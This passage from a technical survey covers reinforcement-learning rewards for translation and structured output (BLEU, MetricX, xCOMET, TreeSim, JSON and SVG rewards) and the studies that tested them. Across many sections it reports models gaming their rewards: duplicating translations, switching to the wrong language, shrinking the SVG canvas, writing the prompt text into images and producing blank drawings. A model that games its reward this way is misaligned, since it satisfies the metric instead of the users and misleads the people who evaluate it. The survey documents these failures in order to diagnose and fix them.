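| Since the minister fell ill, they put off the meeting | 5/10 | 2/9 | 0/8 | 0/7 | 0 |
| The meeting was postponed because the minister was dead | 8/9 | 7/8 | 6/7 | 5/6 | 86 |
| The minister was ill | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 1/1 | 29 |

The first two translations are good. The third gets one word badly wrong but scores far higher than either. The last omits half the message and would get a perfect score without the brevity penalty.

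Developers compute BLEU on a test set from counts summed over all sentences, so some of these misjudgements cancel out when they compare two systems. As a reward, BLEU usually scores one sentence at a time, and the generator moves towards the reference's wording whether or not that wording matters.

### MIXER's gradual move from gold tokens to BLEU

Ranzato and colleagues' 2015 method, MIXER, was an early attempt to train neural translators on BLEU. Rewards were too sparse for REINFORCE to work from a random start. By their measure, an untrained model is in effect choosing among about 10,000 words at each step, while one of their models trained on gold tokens was choosing among about 50. MIXER therefore starts with gold tokens and withdraws them gradually:

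1. Train on gold tokens alone for a number of passes through the data.
2. Keep gold-token training for all but the last two or three words of each sentence. The generator writes those words itself, and REINFORCE adjusts them using the score of the finished sentence.
3. After several more passes, hand over another two or three words, and continue until the generator writes the whole sentence.

Mixing the two kinds of training without this schedule also failed. Ranzato and colleagues used BLEU as the reward for translation and captions. For summaries they used ROUGE-2, the share of the reference's two-word sequences that appear in the output. The middle column below shows the simpler fix for exposure bias, which keeps the gold words as targets.

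| Task and score | Gold tokens | Own words in, gold targets | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation, BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Image captions, BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |
| News headlines, ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |

MIXER did best on every task, but most of its gain in translation may have come from practice on the generator's own words rather than from the BLEU reward. The simpler method, which uses no reward, gained 2.38 points there, compared with MIXER's 2.99. The evidence for the reward is stronger for headlines, where the simpler method made results worse.

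Ranzato and colleagues also trained headline generators on either BLEU or ROUGE-2 and tested them on both. Compared with gold-token training, training on BLEU raised both scores, ROUGE-2 from 13.01 to 15.1 and BLEU from 8.16 to 9.32. Training on ROUGE-2 raised ROUGE-2 to 16.22 but lowered BLEU to 5.80. They concluded that it is important to train on the metric used for testing. Their results also show that a generator can improve on the metric it is trained on while getting worse on another metric meant to measure much the same thing.

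### Whether the reward caused the gains

A higher BLEU score after training on BLEU doesn't prove that the generator learned anything from the reward. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) trained a German–English translator on gold tokens, then continued with REINFORCE on data from the same collection. Each token's reward was the average BLEU score of sampled completions of the sentence from that point. Test BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a constant reward of 1 as a control, test BLEU rose to 30.72.

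A constant reward gives no information about translation, and in theory its average update is zero. Choshen and colleagues attributed the gain to what they called the peakiness effect. Suppose the generator gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and both earn a reward of 1. Sampling the first word raises its logit, the adjustable number behind its probability, by 0.1, while sampling the second lowers the first word's logit by 0.9. The average change is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, but nine updates in ten make the more likely word even more likely. Training rarely returns to the same half-written sentence more than a few times, so the large correction often never happens.

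The translator's probabilities became more concentrated. In the run with the BLEU reward, their average entropy, which is lower when a few words hold most of the probability, fell from 3.45 to 2.82. Choshen and colleagues expected this alone to raise BLEU, because earlier work on language models had matched the gains of a more elaborate training method just by sharpening the distribution.

They also doubted that REINFORCE could correct serious mistakes in a realistic amount of time. They simulated a single choice among 30,715 tokens, with starting probabilities taken from a real translation model. The reward was 2 for choosing the right token, 1 for choosing any of the ten initially most probable tokens, and 0 for choosing any other. After 100,000 updates, the right token had become the most probable only if it had started second. When the real model's first choice was wrong, the right token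 ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the control and got a different result. They used rewards to train models to translate talks in two settings. In one, the model had already trained on the gold translations of those talks. In the other, it had trained on a different collection, so it had more to learn. The table gives BLEU when the model picks the most probable word at each step. The last column shows how much the average probability of the top word rose in the second setting.

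| Training | Same collection | New collection | Rise in top word's probability, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 33.49 | 19.74 | |
| Constant reward | 33.53 | 19.74 | 115% |
| BLEU reward | 33.84 | 22.34 | 89% |
| BLEU reward minus a running average | 34.20 | 24.31 | 95% |
| Minimum risk training on BLEU | 34.52 | 26.98 | 104% |
| Gold tokens from the new collection | | 28.25 | 25% |

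The constant reward barely improved translations. In the new collection, it made them worse at the usual learning rate, so the best version was the one from before training. At a tenth of that rate, it gained 0.09 points. It also sharpened the probabilities more than any of the BLEU rewards, which is strong evidence that sharpening alone doesn't raise BLEU. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, moved more of the gold words out of the lowest ranks.

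Choshen and colleagues used only data of the kind their model had already been trained on, and Kiegeland and Kreutzer suggest that a constant reward could look successful there because there was so little to gain. This explains why the improvement was small, but not why the constant reward achieved all of it. In Kiegeland and Kreutzer's own same-collection test, training with BLEU as the reward gained 0.35 points, while training with a constant reward gained 0.04. The studies also used different model sizes and learning rates, and Choshen and colleagues estimated the reward for each token, while Kiegeland and Kreutzer computed it once per sentence. Subtracting a baseline stopped learning in the first study and helped in the second, so the two training procedures clearly behaved differently, but nobody has isolated the cause. The later study establishes that the content of the reward matters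 when the model has something to learn. A gain of a few tenths of a point still needs a constant-reward control, however, and recent work with random rewards has raised the same doubt about large language models.

Minimum risk training performed best of the reward-based methods in the table. It samples several translations, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and trains the model to increase the average reward weighted by these probabilities. Choshen and colleagues proved that it can converge to parameters that don't maximise expected reward. Even so, it achieved most of the improvement that training on gold translations would have given, without showing the model any.

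### Scores that a network has learned

Because BLEU handles paraphrases poorly, researchers trained neural networks on human ratings of translations. The resulting metrics include COMET, BLEURT, MetricX and xCOMET. Some versions compare the output with a reference, while others, known as quality estimation models, use only the source sentence and the output. Developers can use quality estimation as the reward to train a translation model on text in one language, which is valuable for the many languages that have few reference translations.

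Learned metrics were better rewards than word overlap. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) reports that generators trained on word overlap produced disfluent text full of the right words, and that metrics based on meaning greatly reduced this problem. But a translator trained on BLEURT, a learned metric, can produce absurd sentences that BLEURT scores highly, according to *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025), which cites *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023).

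Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of such faults in *Mending the Holes*. They wanted to improve translation among about a hundred languages using untranslated text. In their example of what can go wrong, a model should have translated an English sentence about gymnastics safety into Chinese. MetricX scores run from −25 to 0, and higher is better for both metrics.

| Output | xCOMET | MetricX |
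|---|---|---|
| A Chinese translation, written twice | 89.97 | −2.91 |
| A Korean translation | 97.90 | −2.36 |
| An English paraphrase | −99.19 (as printed) | −3.08 |
| A Chinese translation with an invented clause | 81.06 | −2.05 |

xCOMET scores do not go below zero, so the minus sign before 99.19 is almost certainly a misprint, and the English paraphrase had the highest xCOMET score of the four. MetricX put all four outputs within about a point of each other, near the top of its scale. Its highest score went to the translation with the invented clause, which adds that athletes can concentrate on training without worrying about safety.

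Repeating the translation exploits the input format of these metrics. Both MetricX and xCOMET can score with or without a reference, and they receive the texts joined together. A second copy of the translation sits where a reference would be, so the network in effect compares the translation with itself. In early experiments, a model with half a billion parameters came to repeat its translation in every output, but the larger models did not.

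### How training spread the faults

Liu and colleagues trained LLaMAX, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, by GRPO with different rewards.

| Reward | Outputs in the wrong language | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.67% | 83.0 |
| MetricX alone | 92.43% | 40.0 |
| MetricX and a language check | 3.96% | 79.1 |
| Full repaired reward | 4.44% | 65.2 |
| Reference translations | 0% | 62.0 |

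When MetricX was the only reward, the share of outputs in the wrong language rose from one in thirteen to nine in ten. GRPO can cause this because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which amplifies small differences. Suppose seven of eight sampled outputs are decent Chinese translations that all score −3.0, and the eighth is in Korean and scores −2.4. The Korean output then gets the same advantage as a single correct answer among seven wrong ones. A slight preference for the wrong language is therefore enough if the reward is consistent about it.

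The damage was visible in BLEU scores, which fell from an average of 15.73 to 1.47 for translation out of the test languages. Liu and colleagues use spBLEU, a version that counts word fragments so that it works in any script. The training signal from MetricX could not reveal the problem, because it rewarded these outputs.

### The repaired reward, term by term

Liu and colleagues' method, WALAR, adds two checks to MetricX. For a source x and an output y,

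r(x, y) = −25 if y is in the wrong language

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + 20 · a(x, y′) otherwise

The first term, q, is the MetricX score without a reference. The second, a, measures whether the words on the two sides match up. A multilingual network converts every word into a vector, and two words count as a pair if each is similar enough to the other in its context. If there are k pairs, m source words and n output words, precision is P = k/n, recall is R = k/m, and

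a = 2PR / (P + R)

Extra words lower the precision and omissions lower the recall. If a ten-word source and a ten-word translation have eight matched pairs, a is 0.8 and contributes 16 points. Adding six words that match nothing would reduce precision to 0.5 and a to about 0.62, a loss of 3.7 points. That loss is more than three times the spread of the MetricX scores in the gymnastics example, so padding no longer increases the total reward.

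However, the alignment term let a generator raise its score by leaving some words untranslated, because a word copied from the source matches itself perfectly. The first language detector that Liu and colleagues tried often missed such mixtures, so they added a second tool that finds and removes passages in another language. The remaining text is y′ in the formula, so copied words add nothing to the alignment score.

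Liu and colleagues chose the weight of 20 based on BLEU rather than MetricX or xCOMET, partly because training towards one neural metric may inflate other neural metrics. BLEU may be crude, but it was the only one of the three that did not resemble the reward. As they raised the weight from 0 to 20 in a validation test, BLEU rose from 12.88 to 19.71, while the MetricX score fell from −4.38 to −5.27. xCOMET was highest at a weight of 5, and all three scores were worse at 25 than at 20.

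The same conflict appears when they remove the alignment term altogether. They write that the full reward did best on both BLEU and xCOMET, but in their table the version without alignment has slightly higher xCOMET scores, 70.84 against 70.25 for translation out of the test languages. The full reward has a much higher BLEU score, 18.11 against 12.38.

### Results on 1,414 language directions

Liu and colleagues also had to correct the evaluation metrics, because ordinary xCOMET and MetricX scores would have rewarded translations in the wrong language. They ran a language detector on every test output and gave the worst possible score to any that failed. They also gave the metrics reference translations, which the reward had not used. The table shows averages over translation into and out of seven languages, but the neural metric averages include only the languages those metrics support.

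| Model | spBLEU | Repaired xCOMET | Repaired MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMAX | 17.27 | 64.97 | −7.42 |
| LLaMAX, imitating its best outputs | 18.82 | 67.27 | −6.70 |
| LLaMAX with WALAR | 19.49 | 71.34 | −5.40 |
| NLLB, an older dedicated translator | 24.32 | 71.24 | −4.84 |

For the second row, Liu and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence, kept the one with the highest WALAR reward and trained on it as if it were a gold output. This achieved 70 percent of reinforcement learning's gain in BLEU but only 36 percent of its gain in xCOMET. Reinforcement learning may have improved the translations in ways that BLEU doesn't measure, or it may have adapted them to the biases of neural metrics, and these averages don't show which. The comparison with NLLB is ambiguous in the same way. NLLB has 1.3 billion parameters, about a sixth as many as LLaMAX. The two score about the same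 on xCOMET, but NLLB scores almost five points higher on BLEU.

The improvement over the starting model is nevertheless probably real. Gemini 3 Flash, a general language model not used in the training, gave the starting model's translations an average rating of 57.25 out of 100 and the WALAR version's 67.03. Native speakers also compared the two versions of LLaMAX without knowing which was which. They preferred the WALAR translation in 42 percent of cases from Azerbaijani into Portuguese, called the two equal in 34 percent, and preferred the original in 24 percent. From English into Kannada, the figures were 51, 39 and 10 percent. The speakers judged only two of the 1,414 translation directions, but their judgments are the only evidence here that doesn't depend on an automatic metric.

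The repaired evaluation still has one weakness, because it uses the same language detector as the reward. Training could favour outputs that the detector misclassifies, and the evaluation would miss them too.

### When the translator moves away from its judge

MetricX had faults before training began, whereas *RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that seemed almost perfect at first and became unreliable as the translator changed. A reward model is a network trained to predict which of two outputs is better. The task was to translate Chinese video subtitles into English, which often requires free translation because the subtitles are colloquial. The reward model learned to prefer translations by GPT-4o, a strong general model, to those of the weaker model the researchers wanted to improve, and it picked the GPT-4o translation 99.5 percent of the time.

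During GRPO training the reward rose steadily, but by GPT-4o's ratings, the gap between its own translations and the trained model's first narrowed and then widened. The trained model had begun to include things that nobody in the video had said, and it ended up worse than a model trained to imitate GPT-4o's translations. Li and colleagues explain that the reward model was trained only on bad translations of the kind the original model wrote. Its 99.5 percent accuracy applied to those, and it had not learned to detect the new mistakes.

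RIVAL therefore trains the two models in turn. After the translator improves, it translates the source texts again, and the reward model learns to tell these new outputs, mixed with some older ones, from the strong translations. On subtitles, GPT-4o's accuracy rating rose from 2.52 for the original model to 3.28 after one reward model update, compared with 2.97 for training by imitation. A second update lowered the rating to 3.06, even though COMETKiwi, a quality estimation metric, rose slightly from 66.27 to 66.49. So retraining the reward model helped but did not remove the problem.

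Li and colleagues gave the reward model a second output, which predicts the BLEU score. The effect was clear in their English-to-Chinese tests on news and similar text.

| Training | BLEU | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.50 | 65.41 |
| Imitation of reference translations | 38.77 | 71.39 |
| Preference reward, first round | 33.34 | 69.64 |
| Preference reward, third round | 30.14 | 71.91 |
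| Preference and predicted BLEU, first round | 34.76 | 69.12 |
| Preference and predicted BLEU, third round | 39.39 | 72.60 |

With preferences alone, BLEU fell below its starting value while COMETKiwi kept rising, but both rose when the reward included predicted BLEU. *Translation with Thought* (2026) reports a similar result for models that reason before they translate. A reward for semantic similarity led to vague paraphrases and words copied from the source, while combining BLEU with COMET made both scores rise. BLEU penalises many good paraphrases, but it also gives little credit for vague wording or for Korean in place of Chinese. Because its errors differ from those of a neural metric, BLEU is useful as a second reward term even where it would be a poor reward by itself.

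RIVAL's subtitle results share a limitation with much recent work. GPT-4o wrote the translations that defined good quality and then rated the outcome, so a model could raise its rating by sounding more like GPT-4o. Pombal and colleagues note that language models used as judges tend to favour outputs from models in their own family.

### One metric as both trainer and judge

Translation researchers had documented many of these hazards before large language models were widely used. Gehrmann argues that reward models and evaluation metrics are the same kind of program, one that scores the quality of generated text, and that two separate communities study them under different names. He sampled up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and found that fewer than 10 percent of their citations crossed between the fields.

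To show the drawbacks of this separation, he ran COMETKiwi, a 2022 metric with 550 million parameters, on a benchmark for reward models that asks which of two similar translations people preferred. For English into Chinese, it chose correctly 86 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for GPT-4o, and for English into German, 68 percent compared with 61. On translations into English it did much worse than GPT-4o, with 59 percent in both cases compared with 71 and 77. The results were mixed, but the benchmark's creators had called for more sophisticated methods without trying an existing metric.

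Gehrmann wants to keep the fields separate because of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, suppose a metric's score is a translation's true quality plus an error, and the two are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. If a developer selects translations that score 10 points above average, they will be 5 points better on average, and the other 5 points will be error. The metric's errors averaged zero before the selection, so it could compare systems fairly, but now it overstates the improvement by a factor of two, and the developer can't detect this from the scores alone.

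The usual remedy is to evaluate with a different metric. In the simple model, a second metric with independent errors would show the true 5 points. But if its errors were the same size as the first metric's and had a correlation of 0.6 with them, it would show 8. Neural translation metrics are trained on similar data with similar networks, so their errors are probably correlated.

Pombal and colleagues call the problem metric interference, defined as using the same or related metrics both to tune a system and to evaluate it. They measured it mainly in a method without training, in which the system samples 20 translations of a sentence and outputs the one that agrees best with the others according to a chosen metric. These are their results for English into Chinese, where the effect was strongest.

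| Method | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable word at each step | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 |
| Selection by COMET | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 |
| Selection by BLEURT | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 |

Each learned metric gives higher scores to the translations selected with it, while BLEU falls by four or five points for both selections. This doesn't prove that the selected translations are worse, since BLEU undervalues paraphrases and several other neural metrics scored both selections above the starting system. Pombal and colleagues found evidence of distortion in individual sentences when they compared selection by COMET with the ordinary output. Sentences whose character overlap with the reference had not changed still gained almost 2 COMET points on average. Normally, when two systems differ by that much, people prefer the higher-scoring one about 95 percent of the time. COMET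 scores were also inflated relative to human ratings. Selection by BLEURT inflated COMET scores too, though less, so selecting with one metric and evaluating with the other is still not a fair test.

Pombal and colleagues found milder effects when a metric only chose the training data. Filtering with COMETKiwi improved the resulting translator on every metric, including BLEU. They expect interference to be weaker when the metric affects the output only through the model's parameters, as it does in both filtering and reinforcement learning, but they did not test reinforcement learning. WALAR's experiment with MetricX alone suggests that interference in reinforcement learning can be extremely strong, because a small bias can become dominant over thousands of updates.

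Pombal and colleagues also offer a correction, MintAdjust. It uses systems that were not tuned on a metric to learn how to predict that metric's score from several others. For a tuned system, it then replaces the suspect score with this prediction. On a 2024 test set, it ranked translations and systems more accurately than the leading metrics for most language pairs, and it required no new human ratings. It depends on other metrics that can detect the fault. If a system produced a Korean sentence instead of a Chinese one, a prediction from xCOMET alone would still be high, but adding BLEU could lower it.

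## XML, JSON and vector graphics: scoring form and content separately

Many structured outputs go straight into another program, which can only read them if they follow a fixed format. JSON, a common text format for passing records between programs, stores data as named fields. A schema lists the fields a record must have and the type of each value. Suppose a generator reads a photographed receipt for order 4 from the shop, and the schema requires an order number, a date and an amount:

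```
Gold:      {"order_id": 4, "order_date": "2023-09-08", "amount": 240}
Output 1:  {"order_id": 0, "order_date": "1970-01-01", "amount": 0}
Output 2:  {"order_id": 4, "order_date": "2023-09-08", "amount": 240
```

Output 1 satisfies the schema but gets every value wrong. Output 2 has every value right, but an ordinary JSON parser rejects it because its closing brace is missing.

*SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for extracting data from images, contains real examples of both problems. One model read a dense page of text and produced a valid record with no correct values. Another took the right values from a chart but put them in a shallower structure than the schema required, and scored zero on every measure. The zeros and the 1970 date in Output 1 are the placeholders that the benchmark's prompt prescribes for required fields a model cannot read. A record containing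 only these placeholders would be valid for almost any image.

A reward for schema validity alone therefore can't distinguish Output 1 from the gold record. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses such a reward only as a temporary supplement to its main reward. The score is 1 for a valid and complete record, 0.5 for valid JSON with missing or mistyped fields, and 0 otherwise. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) combines its form rewards with a language model judge, because generic filler can pass the schema check. The judge is instructed to ignore formatting and score only the content.

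### Comparing XML trees

XML marks up text with nested tags, so an XML document is a tree. A translated software manual must keep the tags that mark its headings, links and button names. Song, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Document Translation via Format Reinforcement Learning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to translate such documents between English and Japanese or Chinese. Their method, Format RL, starts with ordinary training on gold translations and continues with GRPO, using eight sampled translations per document. Its main reward, TreeSim, compares the output tree D̂ with the reference tree D*:

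TreeSim = 1 − EditDist(D̂, D*) / max(|D̂|, |D*|)

EditDist is the smallest number of node insertions, deletions and relabellings that turns one tree into the other, and |D| is the number of nodes. An output that does not parse gets −0.1. Take this reference:

```
<section>
  <title>Saving</title>
  <p>Choose <b>Save</b>.</p>
  <note>Wait.</note>
</section>
```

The tree has five nodes: `section`, `title`, `p`, `b` and `note`. If an output omits the title, one insertion repairs it, so TreeSim is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

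TreeSim ignores the text inside the nodes, but a second reward, Node-chrF, includes it. The scorer lists the nodes of each tree in document order and pairs them by position. Unpaired nodes and pairs with different tags score 0. Otherwise, the pair's score is the chrF of the two texts, which measures how many short runs of characters they share. Node-chrF is the average score over all pairs, excluding those with no text.

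Node-chrF penalizes early mistakes heavily because it pairs nodes by position. If the output omits the title, its `p` is paired with the reference's `title`, its `b` with `p` and its `note` with `b`. Every pair fails and the score is 0, even though all the remaining text is perfect. If the output instead omits the note at the end, three of the four pairs still match and the score is 0.75.

Song and colleagues devised StrucAUC to penalize structural errors more gradually. It uses two scores for each document, the ordinary Node-chrF and an "optimal" version that first finds the best matching between the nodes. It also counts the edits needed to align the trees, with a wrong tag counting as half an edit. At each tolerance k from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.5, a document contributes its optimal score if it needs at most k edits and its ordinary score otherwise. At k = 0, every document contributes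 its ordinary score. StrucAUC is the area under the resulting curve, with k rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The output without a title needs one edit, so it contributes 0 when k is below 1 and 0.75 when k is 1 or more, which gives an area of about 0.64.

| Output | Same tree? | TreeSim | Node-chrF | StrucAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Title missing | No | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 |
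| Note missing | No | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Right tags, every text wrong | Yes | 1 | near 0 | near 0 |

### Which reward improved which measure

Song and colleagues trained models with several rewards and tested each one on 190 documents per translation direction. The table averages their results over the four directions and shows the change from the model trained only on gold translations. XML-Match is the percentage of outputs with exactly the right tree. Content-BLEU and Content-COMET apply BLEU and COMET to the text without its tags.

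| Reward | XML-Match | StrucAUC | Content-BLEU | Content-COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSim | +3.69 | +0.93 | +0.22 | −0.01 |
| XML-Match | +2.90 | +0.65 | +0.32 | −0.08 |
| Node-chrF | +1.19 | +1.71 | +0.82 | +0.04 |
| Content-BLEU | +0.26 | +0.69 | +0.69 | −0.03 |
| XML validity | +0.66 | +0.05 | −0.14 | −0.15 |

Rewards for structure mainly improved structure. The gain from TreeSim was about seven more documents with the right tree, out of 190. In these runs, training with TreeSim as the reward led to a higher XML-Match score than training with XML-Match itself, perhaps because TreeSim gives partial credit and so can rank one imperfect tree above another.

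Validity was the weakest reward. About 95 percent of the starting model's outputs already parsed. If each output had a 95 percent chance of parsing, about two thirds of groups of eight would contain only valid outputs and contribute nothing to training. The remaining groups would train the model to write XML that parses, whether or not it has the source document's tags.

Across eight runs, Song and colleagues found that using Content-BLEU as the reward gave the largest gain in Content-BLEU, but using Node-chrF gave the largest gain in Content-COMET, which is supposed to measure the same quality. They call this reward overfitting, and the headline generators trained on ROUGE-2 showed a similar effect. The evidence is thin, though. The COMET changes in the table are a few hundredths of a point, and Song and colleagues warn that neither metric suits whole documents. In the table's runs, training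 with Node-chrF even led to a better Content-BLEU result than training with Content-BLEU itself.

TreeSim has a more obvious loophole. The translation should have the same tree as the source, so an untranslated copy of the source would get the full reward. The model did not learn to produce copies, probably because TreeSim, unlike MetricX, never scores text higher for being in the wrong language. A translation and a copy with the same tags get the same score, so TreeSim doesn't push the model towards copying. The model had also already learned to translate, so it would rarely have sampled a copy, and a KL penalty kept it close to that starting point.

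The gains also depended on the documents. On a simplified version of the dataset with tags only inside sentences, Node-chrF lowered Content-BLEU for Chinese into English from 32.24 to 28.39, while TreeSim raised it to 34.76. In a human evaluation of 60 English-to-Japanese pages, an annotator preferred Format RL's page 29 times and another model's page 13 times, with 18 ties. The other model had only seen examples in its prompt, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the gold translations.

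### Multiplying or adding the two scores

For JSON, Feng and colleagues multiply a score for content by a score for form. Let F be the field accuracy, the share of the gold record's fields that the output reproduces. The reward is

R = −0.1 if the output is not valid JSON

R = αF² otherwise

where α is 1 if the record satisfies the schema and 0.8 if it doesn't. Output 1 from the receipt example earns 0, and Output 2 earns −0.1. Squaring F makes the last corrections the most valuable. In a record with ten fields, going from five correct fields to six adds 0.11 to the reward, while going from nine to ten adds 0.19.

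They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with this reward and compared it with imitation of gold records.

| Training | Schema satisfied | Field accuracy | Every field right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7% | 45.6% | 4.4% |
| Reward, 14,000 examples | 72.0% | 47.1% | 4.9% |
| Imitation, 14,000 examples | 81.3% | 54.9% | 6.5% |
| Imitation, 50,000 examples | 85.8% | 56.5% | 7.1% |
| Imitation, 50,000, then reward | 86.6% | 56.9% | 6.9% |

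Validity rose by 13.3 points and field accuracy by only 1.5, even though a valid record with no correct values earns nothing. The multiplier partly explains this, because satisfying the schema raises a record's reward by a quarter, as much as raising its field accuracy from 45.6 to 51.0 percent. Structure is probably also easier to fix, because the model can find the required fields in the schema but may be unable to read small print in any of its attempts. Feng and colleagues suspect that the small model had reached the limit of what it could learn from its own outputs, which would also explain why imitation worked better.

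The field measure counts the gold fields in the output but doesn't count invented ones. Because the reward uses this measure, a record can add any number of false fields without losing reward if the schema allows extra fields.

Hu and Wu (2025), in *RL-Struct*, add their scores instead. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write recipes as JSON with five terms, shown here after weighting:

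- 1.0 if the output is valid JSON
- 1.0 if every required key is present
- up to 0.4 for marking the output as a block of JSON code
- up to 0.5 for F1, the word overlap with the gold content
- −0.01 if the length is outside a set range

A perfect recipe scores 2.9. A well-formed recipe with entirely wrong content scores 2.4, while one with perfect content but a missing brace scores at most 1.9. Hu and Wu made the form terms larger so that the model would learn syntax first. They liken these terms to potential-based reward shaping, which is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged, but that guarantee does not cover rewards for a finished output.

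A perfect recipe still earns the most, and the form terms matter less as training proceeds. Once every recipe in a group is well formed, they all receive the same 2.4 for form, which cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group mean. Only F1 and length can then distinguish the recipes. This fits the training curves, in which validity rose during the first 100 steps and content improved more slowly afterwards.

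The model then depends on F1, which Hu and Wu call "an imperfect proxy for semantic quality". If the gold step is "bake for 20 minutes", the incorrect "bake for 200 minutes" has an F1 of 0.75, while the correct "cook in the oven for twenty minutes" has 0.36. Hu and Wu therefore also had GPT-4 Turbo rate the finished model's recipes. Compared with training on gold outputs, their method raised the share of valid JSON from 72.1 to 92.1 percent and the content score from 80.0 to 84.5. F1 makes up 40 percent of the content score and the GPT-4 Turbo rating makes up the rest, so an 11-point rise in F1 could account for the whole gain. Hu and Wu tested removing the validity, key and format terms but not the F1 term, so its contribution is unknown. The trained model's remaining failures were mostly valid JSON with wrong values, along with minor formatting errors.

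Developers can also enforce the form without any reward. Constrained decoding, for example, blocks every token that would break the schema. But enforcing the form does not ensure that the values are correct, and it may make them less accurate. In Hu and Wu's comparison, constrained decoding made all the JSON valid, but the content score was 79.5 and generation ran at about a sixth of the speed. Feng and colleagues found that field accuracy in six commercial models was 1.7 to 5.1 points lower with structured-output modes than with ordinary prompting.

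### Drawings scored by their pictures

SVG, short for Scalable Vector Graphics, describes a drawing as a list of shapes with positions and colours. A program called a renderer turns this code into pixels. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, used this step to train models that convert a picture into SVG code. Their method, RLRF, renders each sampled output and compares the result with the original picture. The reward is a weighted sum of three kinds of score, each limited to the range from −1 to 1:

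R_pixel = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

R_semantic = 1 − 2d

R_length = 1 − (max(0, L − L*/2) / L*)²

In the pixel reward, aᵢ and bᵢ are the values of the two pictures at pixel i, after both pictures are rescaled to the same average and spread. In the semantic reward, d is the distance between the pictures according to DreamSim, a neural measure of visual similarity. (The paper prints a similarity instead of d, but that would make the reward fall as the pictures became more alike.) L and L* are the lengths of the generated and gold code. Code as long as the gold code gets a length reward of 0.75, and code half as long or shorter gets 1.

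The table shows results on 500 difficult images for a 7-billion-parameter model and two older programs that trace shapes without a language model. DINO is a neural similarity score, and higher is better.

| Method | Pixel error | DINO | Tokens beyond gold code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on gold code | 8.60 | 93.00 | 2,800 |
| With RLRF added | 4.01 | 96.31 | 248 |
| VTracer | 4.25 | 95.75 | 12,900 |
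| LIVE | 2.22 | 93.45 | 18,300 |

RLRF halved the pixel error and removed most of the excess code. The exact choice of picture reward made little difference. In tests with a smaller model, every combination of rewards reduced the pixel error from 7.48 to between 4.50 and 4.90. Results were less consistent on kinds of images the model had not trained on. For icons, the DINO score improved from 85.22 to 90.04, but pixel error worsened from 6.16 to 7.38. Rodriguez and colleagues write that RLRF improved every measure on emojis and fonts, but in their table SSIM, a measure of local similarity, fell on both, from 81.85 to 73.87 for emojis.

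They also describe three ways in which early versions of the reward failed:

- SVG code states the size of its own canvas, and the scorer originally rendered both pictures at that size. The model learned to declare a canvas of one unit by one unit, which removed nearly all the detail from both pictures and made them match. Rendering at the original picture's size fixed this.
- The length reward led to shorter and shorter code until the outputs became unusable. Giving it a small weight early in training helped.
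- When the task was to draw a written description, the model wrote the description into the drawing as text, which raised its score from CLIP, a network that compares pictures with text. Rodriguez and colleagues responded by deleting such text before scoring and adding a stronger model as judge.

*RULER* (Ran, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also reports reward hacking with CLIP and aesthetic scores, and replaces them with a six-item checklist written for each instruction.

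Adding form and content caused a different failure in Yan, Wu and colleagues' *Back2Struct* (2026), which converts diagrams into editable SVG. An early reward added a bonus for code that renders to scores for length and visual similarity, and the model began to produce short, nearly empty drawings. These always render, and most diagrams are largely white, so a blank page already looks somewhat similar. The repaired reward is 0 if the code doesn't render. Otherwise it is

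(s − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

where s is the drawing's similarity to the target and s₀ is a blank page's, with negative values set to 0. If a blank page has a similarity of 0.6 and a drawing has 0.8, the blank page earns 0 and the drawing 0.5. A plain sum of the rendering bonus and the similarity would have given them 1.6 and 1.8, so a complicated drawing with even a modest risk of not rendering would have been worse than a blank page. With the repaired reward, 71.5 percent of outputs rendered, compared with 42.8 percent after training on gold code alone.

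### Different code, same picture

All three of these pieces of code draw the same blue rectangle:

```
A:  <rect x="10" y="10" width="80" height="40" fill="blue"/>

B:  <path d="M10 10 H90 V50 H10 Z" fill="blue"/>

C:  <rect x="20" y="20" width="30" height="10" fill="red"/>
    <rect x="10" y="10" width="80" height="40" fill="blue"/>
```

If A is the gold code, training on gold tokens treats B and C as errors. A picture comparison gives all three full marks, because rendering discards everything except the pixels. This is an advantage when the differences are harmless, such as attribute order, but not when they affect editing. To widen the rectangle, someone can change one number in A, but in B they must work out which coordinate to move. C contains a hidden red shape that will appear when someone moves the blue one.

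Such differences arise in training. *RefineSVG* (2026) reports that its model tended to add shapes that lengthened the code without improving the picture, and it introduces a reward for efficient code. However, length is only a rough guide to how easy code is to edit, as B is shorter than A. The tracing programs in the table above show how far the two goals can diverge: LIVE has the lowest pixel error but needs 18,300 more tokens than the gold code.

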